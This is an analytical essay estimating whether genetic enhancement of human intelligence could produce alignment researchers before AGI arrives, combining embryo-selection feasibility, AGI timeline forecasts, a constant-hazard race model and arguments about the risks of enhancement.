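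Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost much of the flexibility of a child's brain, and the developmental processes that might compensate for a disturbance have finished. The skull, the blood-brain barrier, and the immune system make it hard to deliver anything to enough cells. Visscher and colleagues, who are not arguing for enhancement, do not know whether treating adults by editing will ever work for traits that depend on very many genes, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

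Benson-Tilsen's last reason is that the market will support much of the work anyway, because parents want healthy children and the techniques for reducing disease risk are almost the same as those for raising intelligence. He sees no comparable market for most adult methods.

He thinks reprogenetics probably does not need a full trial because natural variation already serves as one. That argument is weak for gains beyond three standard deviations, because very few people naturally fall in that range and the first enhanced children would be the experiment. Adult methods have less chance of producing a large gain, but their results would arrive much sooner.

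Either approach would be enough, so the chance that at least one works is higher than either chance alone but lower than their sum. If reprogenetics had a 30 per cent chance of working and adult methods had an independent 10 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent.

### Where it is legal

Parents in the United States may select embryos, but editing them to make babies is illegal, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working on the technique anyway, and Origin wants to persuade people to reconsider the ban for inherited diseases. In China, a court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after his 2018 announcement of the first babies from edited embryos.

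Visscher and colleagues say that many other jurisdictions also limit embryo selection, permitting genetic testing of embryos only to prevent serious disease. The UK did so when Karavani and colleagues published, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies consider polygenic screening unready for clinics, even where it is legal.

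In a survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues suggest that some countries might allow such editing and that others might then follow for fear of falling behind. Benson-Tilsen expects legal obstacles to give way as scientists show that each component is safe and effective.

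The law may matter less than the biology for the Method factor, because one permissive country would be enough to show that strong enhancement works. Bans have more effect on how soon the research happens and how many enhanced children are born. Benson-Tilsen wants many such children because he expects traits such as wisdom and persistence to be even harder to increase than intelligence, so people who combine those traits with high intelligence would have to arise by chance.

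### A number for the Method factor

Nobody seems to have published a probability that strong enhancement will work, though some researchers have given rough dates. Visscher and colleagues put editing against disease roughly 30 years away, but do not say how confident they are. Carmi has said that bigger gains, particularly for IQ, might be possible in about 20 years.

Any figure is therefore a guess. For a method that works by about 2055 and adds 30 points for a child who would have been average, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that polygenic scores become good enough, a 60 per cent chance after that of safe ways to grow and select or edit the cells, a 70 per cent chance that the children turn out roughly as predicted, and a 90 per cent chance that at least one country permits it. The product is 30 per cent. For 50 points, the third figure should be much lower, because the predictions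 have to extrapolate much further. Halving it makes the product 15 per cent.

The second figure is the most likely to be wrong. It might be higher if we assume that a catastrophe is coming, because AI that becomes dangerous will probably also have become good at biology. Origin is already testing gene editors that researchers designed with the help of AI. But the estimate should be lower than the original figure for the gains Yudkowsky hopes for. A child already headed for an IQ of 145 is likely to start with a high polygenic score, so another 30 points would take her even further beyond anyone on whom geneticists have tested their predictions.

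## Would enhanced people be working before advanced AI arrives?

The first people with strong enhancement would be babies. A precocious teenager might have useful ideas about alignment at 15, but most researchers don't do original work until they are closer to 25. If a clinic could offer strong enhancement in 2031, which would be very soon, the first enhanced researchers would start work between 2046 and 2056. If the method took until 2055, they would start between 2070 and 2080. The Timing factor depends on whether they would start before advanced AI arrives.

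### When forecasters expect AGI

Under the slowest recent forecasts, enhanced people have a fair chance of working before advanced AI arrives. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

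Multiplying those chances by 80 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions. On these figures, there is a 60 per cent chance that AGI would not yet have arrived when enhanced researchers started work in 2050, and a 40 per cent chance if they started in 2065.

In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Portfolio reports that the equivalent date in the 2016 survey was 2061. But researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098, and AI Impacts is not sure why this date is 56 years later than 2042. That gap is more than twice the time an enhanced child would need to grow up, so the choice of question alone can determine whether enhancement is forecast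 to arrive in time.

People close to the leading companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he was still saying it was five to ten years away. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

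The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved even further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

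In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but says that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A child conceived today would still be a toddler at that point.

### Is there more time than that?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks no one has good grounds to be very confident, say more than 80 per cent sure, that it will.

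In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI at 3 to 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 per cent over the following 45 years or so, with a median of about 2075. He warned readers not to trust these numbers much, since he had almost no idea how much more people would need to understand before they could build AGI. He also set a high bar for AGI, which had to work things out for itself and use what it learned to transform the world.

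One of his reasons is that AGI probably needs several major new ideas about intelligence. Some of these ideas depend on others, so people have to find them in sequence. Adding researchers or computers does little to speed that up, especially if most of the researchers are refining existing ideas.

His other main reason is that language models may be less intelligent than they look. A person who talks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics can almost always recognise its ideas in an unfamiliar setting. He thinks we can't assume the same of language models, because they learn from far more text than any person could read and mostly absorb its contents. He has since argued that copying human work explains most of the rapid rise in AI's abilities. He also doubts that AI coding tools will speed up the most important research, because a shortage of code never held it back.

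Many researchers share part of this view. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers in which 52.4 per cent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and only 19.4 per cent were sure that current methods are enough. But a breakthrough could come next year, and AI could help find it.

The strongest evidence against Benson-Tilsen appeared in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed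 that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, drew out what this implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. If she is right,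 coding help and other assistance have removed a bottleneck that Benson-Tilsen thought they would barely ease.

The evidence has serious gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. It also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.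 Benson-Tilsen could say that he meant those contributions.

AI's progress in mathematics is harder for him to explain away. Benjamin Todd recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that in December 2024 the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem until about 2054. In September 2026, an AI system appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, although confirmation may take years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems. Inc. Russia reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI. The proof has passed independent technical checks but still lacks official recognition. Mathematics suits AI because computers can check the answers, but the systems cannot simply have copied these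 proofs, since nobody had written them before.

Todd also compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took six to eighteen. This is a reason to make the Forecasting Research Institute's dates earlier, particularly as its panel answered before METR published. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, and the institute's definition of AGI covers every office job.

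Benson-Tilsen's argument against certainty about when AGI will arrive has held up better than his numbers. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 10 per cent at most, which now looks much too low. But the forecasts of AGI in 2027 rely heavily on one report about one company, and there is still some chance that AGI is decades away.

### A model of the race

How much that chance helps enhancement depends on how long the whole plan would take. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen worked this out for a plan in which someone first creates a method of amplifying intelligence, and the amplified people then solve alignment.

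He supposes enhanced people have no chance of succeeding in the first 20 years after the method exists, while they grow up. They then work through ten successive stages of research. Each stage takes two years on average, but any stage may be much shorter or longer. The plan therefore takes 40 years on average from the day the method exists.

AGI could arrive at any point during the plan. He assumes that the yearly hazard, the probability that AGI arrives in the next year if it has not arrived yet, stays constant. With a hazard of 5 per cent, the probability that AGI has not arrived is 0.95 after one year and 0.95 × 0.95 after two. AGI then has about a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 14 years.

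Suppose the method could exist at year s₁ or at the later year s₂. The reduction in risk from having it at s₁ is

Benefit = ∫₀^∞ f_X(t) × [F_A(t + s₂) − F_A(t + s₁)] dt

Here f_X(t) is the probability density for the plan taking t years once the method exists, and F_A(u) is the probability that AGI has brought catastrophe by year u. A plan that takes t years ends at year t + s₁ or t + s₂, depending on when it starts. The earlier start matters only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. The expression in square brackets is the probability of this, and the integral averages it over every possible length of the plan.

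If the yearly hazard is constant, the integral reduces to a multiplication. Let h = −ln(1 − yearly hazard), so that the chance of reaching year u without AGI is e^(−hu). For a method that exists in 5 years rather than 10, the expression in square brackets becomes e^(−ht) × (e^(−5h) − e^(−10h)). The difference e^(−5h) − e^(−10h) does not depend on t, so it can come outside the integral. This leaves the average of e^(−ht), which is the chance that AGI does not arrive in the time the plan takes.

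That chance is itself a product. AGI has to hold off for the 20-year wait, with probability e^(−20h), and then for each of the ten stages. A stage ends at a rate of 0.5 a year and AGI arrives at a rate of h a year. When two such random events race, the chance that the first one wins is its own rate divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.5/(0.5 + h). So

Benefit = e^(−20h) × (0.5/(0.5 + h))^10 × (e^(−5h) − e^(−10h))

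At a 5 per cent hazard, h is 0.0513 and the three parts are 0.358, 0.377 and 0.175. Their product is 0.0236, which Benson-Tilsen gives as 0.023. Having the method five years sooner would cut the risk of catastrophe by a little over two percentage points. He also gives reductions of 0.042 for having the method in 5 years rather than 15, and 0.018 for having it in 10 years rather than 15.

The result changes drastically with the hazard:

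| Yearly hazard | AGI is as likely as not within | AGI holds off for the 20-year wait | AGI holds off for the ten stages | AGI would arrive in the five years saved | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 66.8% | 67.3% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 23 years | 54.4% | 55.4% | 12.1% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 14 years | 35.8% | 37.7% | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 7 years | 12.2% | 14.8% | 24.2% | 0.43% |
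| 20% | 3 years | 1.2% | 2.5% | 22.0% | 0.006% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures correspond to a chance of about 2 per cent a year that AGI arrives, if it has not already. This is roughly the level at which finishing the plan five years sooner brings the largest gain. At a lower yearly chance, AGI is less likely to arrive in the years saved, and at a higher one it usually arrives long before the plan is finished. Raising the yearly chance from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the gain to less than a fifth, and raising it from 10 to 20 per cent cuts it by a further factor of nearly 70.

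Hassabis and the AI Futures Project expect AGI so soon that a constant hazard matching their forecasts would be higher than any in the table. But a constant hazard poorly describes what such people believe. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, they will presumably conclude that it is harder than they thought and lower their estimates for the following years. Someone who gives a one-fifth chance to a hazard of 2 per cent, and otherwise expects AGI almost immediately, should assign the five years about a fifth of 3.9 per cent, or 0.8 per cent.

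The gain also shrinks if enhanced people take longer to grow up. At a 5 per cent hazard, it is 3.1 per cent if they can start work after 15 years and 1.8 per cent if they need 25.

### What the model takes for granted

Benson-Tilsen assumes that catastrophe is otherwise certain, and says that the results should shrink in proportion if it is not. Someone who puts Default at 50 per cent would halve every figure in the last column.

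He also assumes that the amplified people eventually succeed, so the ten stages always end. Under his figures, the chance that they end within 50 years once the method exists is about 93 per cent. He calls the assumption arguably optimistic. A reader who doubts it has to multiply again by the probability that these people can solve alignment, which belongs to the Effect factor. His estimate also leaves out the Method factor, because it starts counting when the method already exists.

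The third assumption, that AGI's arrival and the plan's progress are independent, is doubtful. In futures where AGI comes soon, AI could also speed up biology and bring the enhancement method sooner. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a credible plan for smarter humans might weaken the motive to build AGI, since people could hope for many of the same benefits at less risk, though he doubts that this effect is large.

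The slow futures in which enhanced people arrive in time are also less dangerous, as the Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe estimates suggested, and this also counts against the plan. One reason, according to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is that governments and researchers will have had longer to prepare. Even the group's slowest scenario, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045, would leave too little time for a child born in 2027, who would be 18.

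### Year 40 or year 50

Benson-Tilsen makes the same point more simply. Suppose a plan is certain to save the world in year 50 if AGI has not arrived by then, and extra effort could move that date to year 40. The extra effort makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those years. At an annual hazard of 5 per cent, the chance of that is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or 12.9% − 7.7% = 5.2%. At 10 per cent, which he considers an extremely aggressive forecast, it is still about 1 per cent.

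This comparison gives nearly the same result as the fuller model. A plan that starts in 5 years finishes on average at year 45, and one that starts in 15 years finishes at year 55. With a 5 per cent hazard, the simple method gives a difference of 4.0 percentage points between those dates, compared with 4.2 in his model.

Both results assume the plan is sped up by a decade, and he concedes that some people will find even five years implausible. One year is a more realistic aim for a donor or a laboratory. Having the method in 5 years rather than 6 reduces the risk by 0.5 per cent at a 5 per cent hazard, 0.1 per cent at 10 per cent, and 0.002 per cent at 20 per cent. If an extremely aggressive forecaster estimates that speeding up the plan by a decade reduces the risk by 1 per cent, a forecaster who puts the hazard at 20 per cent should estimate a reduction of about 0.01 per cent.

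Benson-Tilsen also argues that people in a desperate situation should aim at the few routes that could lead to complete success, even unlikely ones. If AGI is five years away and alignment is very hard, almost nothing will help, so he would rather prepare for the futures in which something can. This is a sensible way to choose among projects, but it doesn't make those futures more likely, and their probability still has to be included in the product. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs the critical events to come after 2027, and any plan that fails if they do.

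### What a halt changes

In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen said that getting enhanced people one year sooner is almost as valuable as getting AGI one year later, if they could solve alignment and nobody else could in time. In his model the two are equally valuable, because the plan's chance of finishing first depends only on the number of years in which AGI could arrive before the plan finishes, and either change removes one of those years.

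A halt can remove far more years of risk than any amount of funding can. If strong enhancement became available in 2031, a halt from now until 2051 would cover the five-year wait and most of the children's upbringing. The next table shows the chance that the plan finishes before AGI if the method exists in 2031, with no halt, a 25-year halt and a 45-year halt. The hazard is assumed to be zero during a halt and to return to its old level afterward.

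| Yearly hazard without a halt | No halt | 25-year halt | 45-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 67% | 95% |
| 3% | 26% | 55% | 93% |
| 5% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 15% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.009% | 2.5% | 74% |

For someone who expects AGI soon, a halt can change a factor more than anything else in the argument. At a 10 per cent hazard, a 25-year halt multiplies the plan's chance by about 14. To get the same result without a halt, somebody would have had to offer strong enhancement in 2006. With a 45-year halt, the disagreement about hazards hardly matters, because the plan is more likely than not to finish before the halt ends.

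These figures depend heavily on when the method is ready. If that is not until 2055, the chance without a halt falls to 25 per cent at a 2 per cent hazard, 3 per cent at 5 per cent, and 0.08 per cent at 10 per cent. The plan would then end around 2095 on average, so even a 45-year halt would be over before the first enhanced adults started work.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt with no end date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their proposal as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The ban's breadth matters because if chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, developers could build AGI soon after it ended, and the hazard would then be higher than before the halt. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually,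 after a very long delay.

Bostrom argues that a long delay would do great harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. At that rate, about 1.5 billion people would die during a 25-year halt. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to risk an operation. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. In most of his calculations, the best delay is a few years at most. It is much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares see the present. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, so counting future generations could change his answer.

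A halt of that length looks politically unlikely. Lifland and colleagues, who expect superhuman AI researchers next year, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A slowdown that cut the yearly hazard from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the plan's chance from 0.009 per cent to about 1 per cent. Enhancement needs either decades of delay or a hazard that is already low, and a forecaster who expects neither should put the Timing factor close to zero.

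## Would smarter people lower the risk or raise it?

If enhanced adults start work before AGI arrives, they might avert a catastrophe (the Effect factor), but they might also help cause one that humanity would otherwise have escaped. Benson-Tilsen explains why he expects a benefit in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and lists every reason he can think of for harm in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He says he does not believe many of the harms as he states them, though some give him real pause.

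### Why more intelligence might help

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research lacks ideas rather than money. He worked on the problem for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, and writes in *New cause area* that more resources "basically" do not help at the moment. He would spend the next dollar on a global ban or on enhancement before alignment research, and admits that this opinion is controversial.

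McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, is more hopeful about ordinary researchers. He suggests splitting hard problems into parts, so that many moderately talented people can match a few exceptional ones, and turning vague problems into concrete challenges that people can make gradual progress on. Both approaches could start today, and the better they work, the less human enhancement would add.

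AI companies need ideas too, so a general increase in intelligence lowers the risk only if alignment gains more from it than the rest of AI research does. Benson-Tilsen expects alignment to gain more because good outcomes are harder to reach than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. McAleese points out that physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a working fusion power station.

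Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there may be no second attempt, which strengthens this argument. People who only want a powerful AI can learn from failures that leave everyone alive, but people who want a safe one may have to get it right the first time, through theory and foresight. McAleese agrees that alignment may need more foresight, planning and mathematical ability than building superintelligence does. The argument is weaker if researchers can learn most of what they need from AI systems too weak to be dangerous, though Default would then be lower too.

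On McAleese's rough figures, the effect of enhancement depends on how much it speeds up alignment research compared with AI research. In 2022 he guessed that superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it arrived at once, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. After 25 years the risk would be 25 per cent. If enhanced researchers then doubled the pace of alignment research and superintelligence arrived ten years later, the risk would be 5 per cent, against 15 per cent with ordinary researchers. But if enhanced people also doubled the pace of AI research, superintelligence would arrive in five years instead of ten. Alignment researchers would make ten years of progress in that time, so the risk would be 15 per cent, the same as without enhancement. If enhanced people tripled the pace of AI research while doubling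 that of alignment research, the risk would be about 18 per cent, higher than without enhancement.

### Could enhanced people keep a halt going?

Solving alignment is only one way enhanced people could help, and Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether it is the most likely one. He has become pessimistic about alignment and thinks they might find another way to make the world safe, which could include stopping AGI for good.

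Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why smarter people might lower the risk. People would want AGI less if millions of brilliant humans were already curing diseases and making everyone rich. AI researchers can now dismiss warnings from clever outsiders who don't know the field, but they would find it harder to dismiss people who were clearly more able than them and knew more about AI. The leaders of AI companies also don't want to die. He expects sufficiently intelligent researchers to recoil from AGI the way anyone who understands infection recoils from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though the virus is invisible.

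This last reason assumes that the danger is real and that more intelligence makes it easier to see. Some of the most accomplished AI researchers disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton takes it seriously, while Yann LeCun thinks it negligible. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, particularly when their salaries depend on it, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. He may be right, but nothing in the researchers' disagreement suggests that another 30 IQ points would settle it.

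### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any theory about AI. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He says this is not really a proof.

He adapted it from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is about status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a cheaper but unreliable one. The researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and about 6 per cent preferred the other group's. The split was almost identical among customers with the unreliable supply, most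 of whom chose to keep theirs.

Their test applies to anyone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. If that person thinks lowering it would be bad too, they believe the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a move in either direction makes things worse. Very few points on a scale are local optima, so that person should explain why the present level is one. Without such an explanation, their view is probably due to status quo bias.

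A second version begins with a poison in the water supply that will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can cancel the effect with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and most people would approve. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord ask why, if the rise is welcome in that case, people should not use the therapy when there has never been any poison.

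The test only shifts the burden of proof, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Someone can pass it by accepting the reverse change. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's genes and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. A critic of enhancement could likewise say that a slightly less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI because it would take longer to build AGI. But it would also take longer to solve alignment, and whether the critic is right depends on which slows down more. Benson-Tilsen's first step therefore assumes an answer to the question his argument is supposed to settle.

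Bostrom and Ord also say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. A wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level, so people could benefit from 5 extra points but be harmed by 50. This caveat applies to strong enhancement, which is a large change.

Benson-Tilsen gives another argument that meets the burden. Laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in people could disrupt society's ability to regulate dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord treat such problems as transition costs, meaning one-time losses accepted in return for a permanent benefit. That reply works for a problem like rewriting school curricula, but not if the transition leads to extinction.

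Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting the burden of proof and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty counts in favour of enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as people are now. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or medicine, but it could not have foreseen AGI either.

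### How enhancement could make things worse

Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new theories. Blue work depends most on difficult ideas, so he would expect enhancement to speed it up directly. Blue work may also attract the most gifted people, who often like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone.

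Blue research is a particular problem for anyone who wants both enhancement and a halt. Inspectors can find large data centres because they use so much electricity and so many chips, but theorists can work with ordinary computers and conversation, and Benson-Tilsen points out that their research is hard to detect or even define. A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, would be hardest to enforce against theorists. If a generation of exceptional theorists grew up during a halt, they might discover how to build AGI with far less computing power, and the halt could fail without anyone building a data centre.

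Red research would gain less from new ideas, but it offers researchers money and status. Children who grew up hearing warnings about AI would also hear about the salaries, and today's recruits join the companies despite the warnings. Companies might also hurry to finish AGI before enhanced people could overtake or stop them. The harm from this rush could come long before the first enhanced child was old enough to help, so it could happen even if the Timing factor fails.

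Regulators would gain least from human enhancement. Persuading a government to restrict AI takes legwork, repeated explanation and time for people to change their minds, and most of those people are already alive and will never be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen suspects there is a threshold beyond which people breaking a rule can stay ahead of those enforcing it, as with tax evasion or pirated films.

He also worries about who the first enhanced people would be. If most countries banned the technology, the ones that allowed it might also be the ones that ignored agreements on AI. Parents who chose it early might be unusually confident in technology and pass that confidence on, and their children could become overconfident from always being the cleverest people around. He hopes that wide access would let the majority restrain a reckless minority. But he expects equal access only after an expensive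 early stage, and the first enhanced people to grow up matter most to the argument.

He generally answers that these objections describe problems that need more intelligence to solve. If society steers its smartest people into building dangerous AI, somebody has to work out how to change that, and nobody has. This is reasonable over a long enough period, but in the period that matters, the same society would be steering the enhanced people while they tried to change it.

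His most detailed objection is that AI companies would turn extra intelligence into results more efficiently than alignment researchers would, which is the opposite of what the argument about surgeons and knives suggests. He argues that the companies can run many experiments, combine ideas from different groups and employ people on separate projects in parallel. Alignment researchers mostly learn why proposed solutions fail, and each of them has to understand the earlier failures before making progress. Their work also depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ measures poorly.

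The two arguments are easier to reconcile if they concern different people. Benson-Tilsen says that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent researchers, while AI companies can also use many people who are only somewhat more intelligent. Suppose a million children who would have averaged 100 gain 30 IQ points. The number above 130 rises from about 23,000 to 500,000, a factor of 22, and the number above 160 rises from about 32 to 23,000, a factor of roughly 700. If they gain only the 7 points that embryo selection might offer, the number above 130 rises by a factor of about 3 and the number above 160 by a factor of about 6. Larger gains therefore favour alignment more, but smaller gains will be available first and will mostly produce people AI companies can use.

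### The argument from power to do harm

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader case against enhancing intelligence alone, which Harris (2010) summarizes and then criticizes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They argued that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do equally great good. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill millions, for example with engineered diseases, and a large population will always include a few people who want to. Cognitive enhancement speeds up science, so they thought it would increase this danger until someone found an effective way to improve people's morals, which they believed was a long way off. They said moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective method ever existed.

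Even a small number of dangerous people can create a large risk, as an invented example shows. If 1,000 people can cause a catastrophe and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If enhancement doubles the number of people able to do it, the chance rises to 18 per cent.

Harris, a bioethicist, denies that it is easier to harm people than to help them. In 2009, for example, a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people aboard within moments. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. Harris adds that catastrophe can come from incompetence as well as malice, and that better thinking might reduce incompetence but better morals would not. While people waited for better morals, some would die from diseases that faster science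 could have cured. He also says that anyone as averse to risk as Persson and Savulescu ought to favour making people less intelligent, which he considers absurd.

Harris's argument is persuasive for disease, where scientists have a long record of finding cures after an outbreak. It fits AGI badly, because the rescue has to be ready before the first disaster, and nobody has one. Persson and Savulescu's remedy, improving people's morals, also fits AI badly. They feared people who want to do harm, whereas most writers on AI catastrophe fear developers who mean well and make a mistake. Better morals would help if the mistake came from greed or haste. But Benson-Tilsen has said that personality seems significantly harder to model genetically than other traits, so parents probably can't select for caution as well as they can for intelligence.

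### A difference between two probabilities

Suppose enhancement has a 5 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of causing one, so that it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If the chance of causing one were 6 per cent, or the chance of averting one were 2 per cent, enhancement would instead raise the risk by 1 point. Nobody can estimate either number to within a factor of two. If each could be half or double its stated value, the effect could be anything from a 3.5-point increase in risk to an 8.5-point reduction.

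The baseline risk of catastrophe affects both how much enhancement could help and how much it could harm, because enhancement can avert a catastrophe only if one would otherwise happen and can cause one only if humanity would otherwise have survived. Suppose that enhanced people arrive in time, that they save humanity in 10 per cent of the futures that would have ended in catastrophe, and that they cause a catastrophe in 6 per cent of the futures that would have been safe.

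| Baseline risk | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.4% | 4.4 points higher |
| 37.5% | 3.75% | 3.75% | none |
| 50% | 5% | 3% | 2 points lower |
| 90% | 9% | 0.6% | 8.4 points lower |

Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed has little to lose from enhancement, which may be partly why Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen like it. Someone who accepts AI researchers' median estimate of a 10 per cent risk should be much warier, because enhancement would lower that risk only if enhanced people were more than nine times as good at saving doomed futures as at ruining safe ones. The top of the table may understate the case for enhancement, because alignment is fairly easy in many safe futures, and clever people would find those futures hard to ruin.

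Uncertainty about whether enhancement would lower or raise the risk also reduces the expected benefit. Someone who sees a 60 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 2 points, should expect a reduction of 0.4 points. Some risk-averse decision rules would give the possible harm more weight than this average does.

### What very able people actually achieve

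The benefit also depends on how much people of higher ability discover and what they choose to work on. The best-known evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed thousands of Americans who did very well on university entrance tests before they were 13. Even within the top 1 per cent, the highest scorers later earned more science doctorates, published more research and obtained more patents than the lower scorers. The researchers found no level of ability above which higher scores stopped predicting greater achievement.

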